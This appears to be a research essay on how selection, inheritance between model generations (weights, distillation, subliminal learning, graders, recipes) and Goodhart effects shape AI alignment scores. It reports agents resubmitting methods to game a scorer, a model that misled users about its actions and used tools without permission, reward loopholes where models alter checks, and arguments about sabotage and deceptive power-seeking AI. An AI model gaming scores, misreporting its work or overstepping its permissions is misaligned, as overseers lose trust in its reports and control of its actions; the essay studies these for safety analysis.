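scoreᵢ = √r · C + √(1−r) · Eᵢ

C is the part that all variants share, such as the effect of a common base model, and Eᵢ is the part specific to variant i. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r is the correlation between any two variants' scores. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which variant wins. The individual part contributes a standard deviation of √(1−r) to each score, so the winner's expected lead is √(1−r) times what it would be if the variants were independent.

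With a correlation of r = 0.9 between variants, the expected lead of the best of 27 falls from 2.0 standard deviations to √0.1 × 2.0, or about 0.63. The expected lead is 0.56 for the best of two independent candidates and 0.85 for the best of three, so the 27 variants are equivalent to between two and three independent candidates, which is called the effective number of candidates. At the same correlation, 1,000 variants are equivalent to about four independent candidates, and a million to about ten.

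The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, because measuring r would require the scores of many private variants from several developers. The discount applies only when the standard deviation is the spread among models from unrelated sources, not within one developer's batch.

The table applies the calculation to the counts above.

| Choice | Candidates | Basis of the count | Expected lead if independent (standard deviations) | Expected lead with r = 0.9 |
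|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes for one fault in a small model | about 150 | reported by Chen and colleagues | 2.65 | 0.84 |
| Remedies tried on a Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint | more than 50 | reported by Chen and colleagues | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| Meta's variants on the main leaderboard | 27 | estimated by Singh and colleagues | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| Finalists for release | 3 | guess | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Developers within 13 points of the leader | 9 | counted from Epoch AI's table | 1.49 | 0.47 |

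The number of candidates affects the lead less than their similarity does. Going from 27 variants to 150 raises the expected lead by about a third, whereas a correlation of 0.9 between variants cuts it by more than two-thirds. A developer would usually get a better winner by trying a few very different recipes than by making many small adjustments to one.

Selection on any single test is weaker still when the developer considers several. Singh and colleagues describe the choice of a final model as a compromise among many evaluations, in which a clear lead on a leaderboard can be decisive. If a developer picks the best of 27 independent candidates by their average on four unrelated tests, the winner's expected lead on each test is 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 2.0 if the developer had used that test alone. Selection on an alignment test is therefore weak when the test is one of 20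 considerations, even if the developer compares many models.

Choosing among variants also cannot change a trait they all share. If every variant learned flattery from the same feedback data, the developer will release a model that flatters users whichever variant it picks. Selection can affect this trait only when someone compares the model with one that lacks it, such as a rival's product or a model built from different data.

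### When the leader changes

Customers make this wider comparison. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Epoch counts 17 new leaders among AI models in little more than two years, but most of these changes were much less than a round of selection. Epoch treats any rise in the estimated top score as a change of leader, even when the rise is well within the margin of error. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 at the top with a lead of half a point, while the uncertainty in each score spans about ten points.

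Both of those models also came from OpenAI. Going by the scores and release dates in Epoch's table, the lead changed companies only twice between August 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it in November, and OpenAI regained it in December with GPT-5.2 Pro. Otherwise, OpenAI's models replaced one another in the lead. On one day in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous best, but OpenAI's scored slightly higher.

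The top model on Chatbot Arena has sometimes changed even faster. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with another version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that one company could top the ranking twice in a week without testing several variants at once. If they are right, some of the turnover that looks like competition between companies comes from each company choosing among its own variants.

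Even a real change of company is only a small part of a round of selection, because the losing companies stay in business, unlike the discarded models in the ten-by-ten example. Companies that trail the leader keep releasing models and often match its earlier scores. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

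The Price equation can be used to estimate how much selection weakens when the losing developers keep some influence. Suppose that nine developers start out with equal influence on the next generation of models. If the next generation descended entirely from the best of the nine, selection would raise the average score by 1.49 standard deviations. If the leader instead doubled its share of influence, from one-ninth to two-ninths, and the other eight divided the rest equally, the average would rise by 0.19 standard deviations, one-eighth as much.

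Copying makes the calculation less certain. A company that falls behind can study the leader's published methods or train on its models' answers, and may pick up the traits that made the leader successful. Those traits can spread even if no company fails and no customer switches. Epoch's figures do not separate copying from progress the followers would have made anyway, so the true effect of a change of leader could be well above or below one-eighth of a round.

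The index measures capability, but customers may care more about price, speed or the software their company already uses. Flagship models from different companies differ in more ways than variants of one model do, so the effective number of flagship models is probably closer to the actual count. Market selection is therefore slow, but it can act on properties that all of one developer's candidates share.

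### Automated researchers as a source of candidates

AI agents can now produce and test candidates without a person running each experiment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and revise their methods on an open research problem. Chen and colleagues had similar agents work on ten known faults, including deception, compliance with dangerous requests and made-up facts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

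In each attempt, an agent reviewed earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote down a method, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

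The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. A developer can therefore afford many more attempts with agents, which affects how the results look. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents did better on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. But the agents had roughly 150 attempts at each fault, while the people had about four. If all the methods were independent draws from the same distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four about 97 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result. They also decline to treat the results as a direct comparison, because the people had no chance to revise their ideas.

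Anthropic's summary of the study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent on average. This compares the best of many attempts with the average of a few. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at 20 per cent.

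The agents' attempts were very similar. In 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of the methods trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The effective number of candidates was therefore probably far below 150. A rule that rejected unoriginal proposals made the winning methods more novel. In later audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

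A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. Cohere had also entered one model twice, but to measure the effect of chance. One lucky repeat by an agent reached the top three for its fault before the researchers excluded it.

The scores kept rising even though the methods were so similar, probably because the agents could read and extend one another's code. Each new recipe could start from the best one so far, which made the search cumulative. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the final result fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the gap, though each version was run only once. Automation may therefore matter more because it allows more rounds than because it allows more candidates in each round.

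Even after heavy selection, for all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using varied tests seems to have protected the search from some of the errors in each test.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model of commercial size, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher to improve the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried its 50 or so remedies in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 per cent. The 65 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because here the same auditing tool, Petri, was used both to guide the search and to measure the result.

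A developer that releases a model every three months could in principle fit 36 searches of this length between releases, but only for faults that show up quickly. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing each attempt to correct one of those may require many long runs.

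## What one model generation passes to the next

A search for better recipes gives a line of models a lasting benefit only if the next release keeps what the search found. For maize and mice, a single heritability figure works well because genes carry most of what parents pass on. AI models have no common carrier like genes. A new model can start from an older model's weights, train on its answers, be scored by the same graders, follow the same recipe, or learn from text about the older model. The older model may also have done some of the research behind the new model's design. Each channel passes on different things, and closing one leaves the others open.

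Developers first pretrain a network, starting with random weights and training it to predict huge quantities of text. This produces a base model, which they then post-train. Because pretraining is slow and expensive, developers often build several releases on one base model.

### Weights, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Weights can be copied exactly, so a model that starts from an older model's weights begins with all of the older model's habits, including those no test has found. It keeps whatever further training does not change. Of the ways one generation can pass traits to the next, copying weights comes closest to the full inheritance in the ten-by-ten example. A developer ends this inheritance by pretraining a new base model from random weights.

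In September 2026, OpenAI discarded GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October, but planned to keep much of what went into the model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* (Digital Trends) describes two faults that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had explained to The Wall Street Journal. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky.

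Digital Trends adds that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models and is investigating what caused the problems. Reusing it would mean discarding one round of post-training but keeping the pretraining. That would remove the faults if they came from post-training, for example from rewards for finishing tasks regardless of how the model did so. But if the base model learns such behaviour unusually easily, the next models built on it will start with the same tendency.

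The faults may also be hard to separate from the model's strengths. GPT-6.1 Astra handled complex jobs on its own and gave up less easily than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard. So a developer who selects for persistence could bring back the habit of continuing without permission, even after discarding the model that first showed it.

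### Training on an earlier model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model. The student picks up any trait that appears often enough in the teacher's answers, such as their style or the kinds of request the teacher refuses. A developer who dislikes one of the teacher's habits can try to filter out the answers that show it.

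Filtering does not always work. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the main experiment on small public models and extends it.

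The researchers made each teacher by giving an ordinary model a standing instruction, for example that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continued sequences of random numbers, producing 30,000 short lists. The researchers removed any that broke the required format and kept 10,000. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction, on these lists. They trained a control student on lists from a model that also had no such instruction, then asked both students about their favourite animals.

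The students often shared their teachers' preferences. In an extension to politicians, the control student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a teacher primed to favour Trump named him in about 78 per cent. Someone reading the training data would have had trouble predicting this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the number lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

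The effect varied with the animal, the model and the type of data. When the teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers, the student was less likely than the control student to name that animal. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the effect was stronger when there were fewer possible numbers, perhaps because the signal was less spread out.

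Copying also had side effects. In the animal experiments, the Qwen student was asked to name one animal, and the share of its answers that did so fell from about 99 to about 50 per cent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 colour preferences in a Qwen model and found that a student's preference for a related colour can increase more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known trait could miss such changes.

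### Between which models traits pass

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how the trait passes from teacher to student. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to them to change the model's behaviour. The team found that instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector. Almost none of the trait reached the student when they removed the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers used to train the student. Adding the vector without any instruction was enough to pass the trait on. The trained student had developed a similar vector, and neutralising it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

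This account also predicts which traits will pass to students. In Qwen, steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated preferences, and students trained on numbers did not learn those preferences either.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student must share a base model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to how steering vectors work. A cat vector makes any model talk about cats, but its effect on the next number in a list differs between models, so a different model learns little from the numbers. They found that steering OLMo, another public model, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. This evidence is indirect because they did not train one model on the other's numbers.

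Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal inheritance does not require a shared base model. A fresh pretraining run may therefore not end it. They used small public models whose training histories differ in known ways. Some have the same starting weights but were trained on the text in a different order, while others were trained on the same text from different starting weights. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared the students with controls. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

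| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
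| OLMo models with different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition. When Pythia models differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. But the effect was much smaller without a shared base model. The median gain fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 in Pythia and from 9.6 to 2.5 in OLMo, and these medians exclude the many students that did not beat every control. A few pairs gained much more, and the largest gain between Pythia models that differed in both respects was 61 points.

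These experiments used small models and trivial preferences. With Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered, which a commercial developer would avoid. The OLMo students kept nearly all of their language ability. Tang and colleagues also caution that larger models or other kinds of traits may behave differently. The earlier finding therefore still holds in a weaker form, in which sharing a base model isn't required for transfer through unrelated numbers but makes it much stronger.

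The difference largely disappeared in a second set of experiments, where the teacher passed on its word probabilities rather than finished text. The student wrote a continuation, the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word at each position, and the student adjusted its own probabilities towards the teacher's. Students whose base model differed from the teacher's had no consistent disadvantage. A teacher's preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher passed on more of that preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did.

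Much of this transfer seems to occur because the teacher's probabilities show how likely it was to mention bears, even where the text never does. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from the smaller to the larger of two Pythia models. A developer could use the same method, but only for a trait it already suspects.

A test of the teacher does not fully predict what its students will learn. In these experiments, the teachers learned their preference for bears from documents the researchers wrote. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher became about as fond of bears but passed on much less of the preference. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person ones did, but reduced transfer to the students. Similarly, two models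 with equal scores on an alignment test could pass on different traits to their students.

### Graders, practice tasks and recipes

A new model can resemble an old one without taking anything from it directly if both went through the same training process. Many developers use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers, to score a new model's answers during post-training. A developer who reuses a reward model carries over its errors unchanged. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will push each generation towards long answers, whatever weights that generation started from. Fresh human judgements can weaken this effect, but may not remove it if the judges follow the same instructions as before.

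Developers also use one language model to grade another, which can pass on traits more directly, as the experiments with next-word probabilities suggest. Tang and colleagues describe a closely related method that turns the teacher's probability for each word the student writes into a reward for that word. The student trains only on its own text, but the rewards can still reflect the teacher's preferences. An ordinary reward model gives a whole answer one score, which carries far less information, so the transfer measured in the experiments with next-word probabilities should not be taken as an estimate for reward models in general.

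Practice tasks, or training environments, are software, so developers can copy them just as exactly. An environment might ask a model to repair a program and reward it when the program passes a set of checks. If the model can pass by changing the checks, that loophole stays in the environment until someone fixes it. A weak model may never find the loophole, but a stronger successor might find it within days, so reusing an environment can give a new model a fault that its predecessor never showed.

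Recipes consist of code, settings, choices of data and what the staff remember about what worked. The written parts are easier to copy accurately than the remembered parts. Both carry the test's errors forward, because people reuse methods that scored well. The shared forum in the searches that Chen and colleagues ran passed on recipes in the same way, over hours. A recipe's benefit may not carry over to the next generation if the new base model responds to it differently, and a radical change of design can make old settings useless. Companies can also lose some of what staff remember when people leave. Those who join a competitor take some of that knowledge with them, so the recipes of one company's successful model can influence another company's next one.

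### Text by and about earlier models

Pretraining text comes largely from the public internet, which now contains many answers written by AI models, as well as news reports and arguments about how such models behave. A new network trained on this text learns how AI assistants typically sound and behave. This copying is loose because the text overrepresents whatever people found worth posting and covers models from many companies.

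The bear experiments show that training a model on documents about a preference can be enough to give it that preference. The documents presented bears as the animal people love most, and teachers trained on them acquired a preference for bears and passed it to students. Transfer fell steadily as Tang and colleagues removed the statements about bears from more of the documents, and it became negligible once none were left. About 500 documents could be enough to produce a teacher that passed the preference on, provided training lasted as long as it did with larger sets.

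The researchers gave their models these documents in concentrated form after pretraining. In a real pretraining run, text about AI assistants is a small part of the data, and reports that describe a model's faults may also teach later models that the faults are unwelcome. The experiment therefore shows that the channel is possible but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice. A developer could narrow it by removing text written after a certain date or text that looks machine-made. Filtering by date would leave the model without recent knowledge, and machine-made text is hard to identify because it often has no label.

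### Research done by earlier models

Earlier models now do part of the work of building later ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into research and engineering. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training. The company says its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026.

A newer figure is meant to cover the whole process. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a measurement that Anthropic published that September. The share was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading work that reaches AL4, its label for a level of automation at which Claude works under human supervision, not fully autonomously. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

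The raters come from the same family as the models they rate. If Claude tends to overstate its part in a project, the figure will be too high, and changing the rating model could change the figure even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also says that independent evaluators working inside the company will monitor such metrics.

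METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that Anthropic does not publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence allowed several interpretations.

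Neither measurement shows how much a successor inherits. A model can write most of its successor's code and pass on almost none of its character. Its traits could be passed on if they influence decisions that shape the successor, such as which training examples to keep or which experiments to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the more serious possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or tamper with the training of future models.

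Human review is the main safeguard, but The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company warns that under full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, rare misalignment could compound from one generation to the next. Even frequent mistakes would compound only if those in one generation made similar ones more likely in the next, and nobody has yet shown this in a real line of models.

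### Domestication or natural selection

There are good reasons to doubt that traits accumulate over generations of AI models as they do in living things. A disposition that exists only in the old weights disappears when a developer pretrains a new base model, even if no one had noticed it. Engineers also decide what to change. If a model flatters its users, they can trace the habit to the feedback data, replace the data and test the result, while a maize breeder has to wait for a better ear to appear. Engineers can also return to an abandoned design or combine ideas from unrelated models. Finally, cumulative selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, and a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent, which was Harris's reason for doubting the biological model.

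Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich developed the philosophical side of this objection in 2025. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents gain more control over it. They compare AI development to domestication, since people choose which AI systems to keep and can favour docility and obedience, as breeders have done with animals. Even a highly competitive market need not produce selfish machines if buyers want helpful ones.

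They were answering Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how successfully they spread. He thinks competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. A company that holds back out of caution falls behind one that does not. On this argument, it matters little that people make the decisions, because competition leaves them little choice.

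The two sides disagree mainly about how much freedom AI companies have as breeders. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could become a grave danger. Hendrycks's argument does not require AI systems to escape control before selection begins. Domestication better describes today's leading models, since companies decide which models to train and run. OpenAI cancelled a model that was in several ways better than its current one, which shows that a company can give up a release even under heavy competition. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the conduct of its agents.

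Large changes can still accumulate under domestication, as the Illinois maize lines show, and these can include changes in traits that the breeder never selected. A model's engineers can design out a fault they know about, but they have no reason to fix one that the alignment test misses or rewards. When they carefully preserve whatever worked, they preserve that fault too. Deliberate design should therefore lower the heritability of known faults much more than that of unknown ones.

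Research by AI models could also reduce the breeders' control over variation. In the model that Harris analyses, people decide which successors get computing power, but existing AI systems determine which successors are available. Neither domestication nor natural selection quite fits this arrangement. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a step towards it, although people there still supervise the work.

### What survives fresh pretraining

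Only the reuse of weights stops completely when a developer pretrains from random weights. The old graders, environments and recipes remain available for the new base model's post-training. Text about earlier models reaches the new network during pretraining. Teachers can also influence the network once it has learned enough to respond to them. Tang and colleagues found that a student network 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step pretraining run learned almost nothing from well-trained teachers. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire a preference when the teacher supplied its probabilities. A trait lost with the old weights can therefore return later through a teacher.

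A chance quirk that doesn't affect a model's scores can reach a new base model almost only through the old model's outputs, and outputs unrelated to the quirk usually transfer it weakly between different base models. A habit that graders reward is much more likely to return, because training with the same graders will reinforce it again. Fresh pretraining therefore protects well against random drift but poorly against errors shared by several generations of tests and graders.

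Even weak inheritance could matter. In the ten-by-ten example, repeated selection overtook a single choice among 100 once heritability exceeded about 0.07. No published measurement shows whether an advantage on an alignment test is that heritable after fresh pretraining. Comparing one year's models with the next year's would not settle this, because engineers improve many things at once and the later models may score higher for reasons unrelated to the previous winner.

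Animal breeders deal with this problem by keeping an unselected line as a control, and a developer could do something similar with small models. It would pretrain two new base models in the same way, then post-train one with the teacher outputs, graders and recipe of last year's winner and the other with those of an average candidate. Suppose the winner had led the average by 7.5 points on a fresh set of requests, and the successors, averaged over several repeats, scored 82 and 80. The two-point difference would put heritability at 2/7.5, or about 0.27. The developer could then use the winner's materials for one channel at a time to find out where the inheritance came from.

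## When a higher score stops meaning a better model

Inheritance determines how far a line of models can raise its score, but a large rise does no harm by itself. As long as score and true value follow a joint normal distribution with a fixed positive correlation, expected true value rises in proportion to the score, however far selection goes, and the only Goodhart effect is the regressional one.

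In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the error in the score be correlated with true value and find that true value still grows without limit. They assume that true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation between true value and score.

Selection weakens the correlation between test score and true value among the candidates that pass. If the overall correlation is 0.5, it falls to about 0.23 within the top tenth of scorers and 0.18 within the top hundredth. A developer who compared only finalists might conclude that the test had stopped working, although the finalists would still be much better than the average candidate. True value stops rising with score only if the underlying relation between them breaks down.

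### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people thousands of times richer than average, whereas human height has a light tail and nobody is ten times as tall as average.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a selector who accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold, where the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. They prove that, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of accepted candidates grows without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit. They also prove that it falls back to the average across all candidates if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value. They call this outcome catastrophic, although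 the selector does no worse than by choosing at random.

The results differ because very high scores arise in different ways. When model quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a good model and a good deal of luck. It most likely comes from an ordinary model with one enormous error when the error has a heavy tail.

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 happens to trigger a grading fault that adds ten standard deviations to its score, whatever its true value. Among the others, score and true value have a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of ten candidates then has an expected true value 0.76 standard deviations above average, and the best-scoring of 100 is 1.14 above. For the best of 1,000, the figure drops to 0.68, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one candidate has triggered the fault, and such a candidate will win. (Strictly,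 this error has an upper limit, but it acts like a heavy tail over this range.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four regimes by what happens to true value as selection becomes extreme.

| Regime | True value under extreme selection | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative among top scorers | Heavy-tailed true value, independent light-tailed error |
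| Benign | Approaches its maximum, though the correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero | Normal true value and normal error |
| Weak | Stays below a limit short of its maximum | Light-tailed true value, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed true value, heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger for worse candidates |

An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), defines the weak and strong regimes differently. It uses the correlation between score and true value among top scorers, which is near zero in the weak regime and negative in the strong one. Under that definition, the regime is strong when true value has an upper limit and the error is independent and follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail). Average true value in that case rises at first and then returns to where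 it started, which Majka and El-Mhamdi would call weak. Anyone who claims that a test is in the strong regime therefore needs to state which definition they are using.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also draw a practical rule from the power-law case. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, a selector should keep at least about half of the candidates. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious because it marks roughly where the score stops ranking the top candidates correctly, and those candidates can still be far better than average. It also assumes that true value has a ceiling, so nearly all the top scorers are close to perfect and their scores differ mainly by luck.

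In the worst case they construct, the test's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. Selection then drives true value down without limit. A developer who checked only the error's average and variance would find nothing wrong.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores for the written texts were close to normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings had heavy tails. Light tails in the total score suggest light tails in the error, since the error is part of the score. But samples of this size provide little evidence about faults that occur once in a million texts.

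Heavy-tailed luck is a bigger risk in a single large search than in a long series of small ones. Ten rounds of best-of-10 selection involve only 100 candidates, so there is about a one in ten chance that the grading fault in the example affects any of them. If successors don't inherit the fault, the developer loses about one round of progress. If all of them inherit it, they get the same bonus, so it no longer affects the choice among them. In an automated search through thousands of recipes, the fault would probably appear in the first round.

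### Bad candidates with more variable scores

Light-tailed errors offer no protection if their size depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed, candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates are scored exactly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores go to near-average candidates with large positive errors, and as the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average.

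In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for a true value with upper and lower limits. If the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the true value, the most extreme scores come from the true value with the widest spread. If that is the lowest true value, hard selection does worse than choosing at random. They confirmed this in simulations with batches of up to 512 candidates, and one of the tests that failed had ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. An alignment test could behave this way if careful models scored consistently while erratic ones scored very high on some runs and very low on others.

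Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins. They study problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Right answers have scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, wrong answers have scores with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, and both follow bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, comparing more answers helps at first. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

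n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

After that, the chance of choosing a right answer falls towards zero. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the formula puts the crossing at about 260 answers. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the crossing is at about 270,000. The formula is rough, and a calculation with exact average top scores gives numbers several times larger, but the crossing still depends heavily on the standard deviation of wrong answers. Few developers could tell 1.2 from 1.3 with the handful of candidates they compare in a round.

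### A relation that bends

The grading fault and the erratic models put the wrong candidate at the top of a single batch. The relation between score and quality can also hold throughout the first batch but fail at higher scores, which is the usual form of the extremal Goodhart effect. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on. Past some length, extra words no longer improve an answer, but they still raise its score.

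The simplest bent relation is a parabola. Let s be a candidate's score in standard deviations above the first batch's average, and suppose that

true value = s − 0.1s²

True value peaks at 2.5 when the score is 5, and falls back to zero when the score reaches 10. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 and has a true value of about +1.9. Ten fully inherited rounds of best-of-10 selection produce a score of 15.4 and a true value of about −8.

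One-shot selection would almost never get past the peak, because it would need about two million candidates to reach an expected top score of 5. Inherited selection passes the peak in the fourth round. The table follows the line, using the winner's expected score in each round.

| Round | Average score of the batch | Correlation of score and true value in the batch | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
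|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.94 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.47 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 6.2 | −0.85 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 9.2 | −0.99 | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 13.9 | −1.00 | 15.4 | −8.3 |

In the first batch, the correlation between score and model quality is 0.99, about as high as any test could achieve. By the fifth, the higher-scoring models are usually worse, but a developer who goes by the score sees ten equal improvements.

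With a heritability of 0.3, the same line would move more slowly. After ten rounds, its inherited average score would be 4.6, almost exactly at the peak. The line would still fall below its starting point, but only after 22 rounds.

The coefficient of 0.1 is invented, and the result depends on it. With a coefficient of 0.01, ten fully inherited rounds would end at a true value of +13, and the peak would be at a score of 50. The example shows that cumulative selection can reach a failure that one-shot selection could not, but developers need evidence about their particular test to know whether such a failure is near. The parabola also makes the decline accelerate, whereas in practice the true value might level off, for example if extra length stopped helping but did no harm.

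### When shared improvements run out

Earlier rounds of selection can also change the relation between score and true value. Some changes to a model raise both, while others raise the score at the expense of true value. Developers have every reason to adopt the first kind, and once they have adopted them all, the remaining candidates differ mainly in how they trade score against true value.

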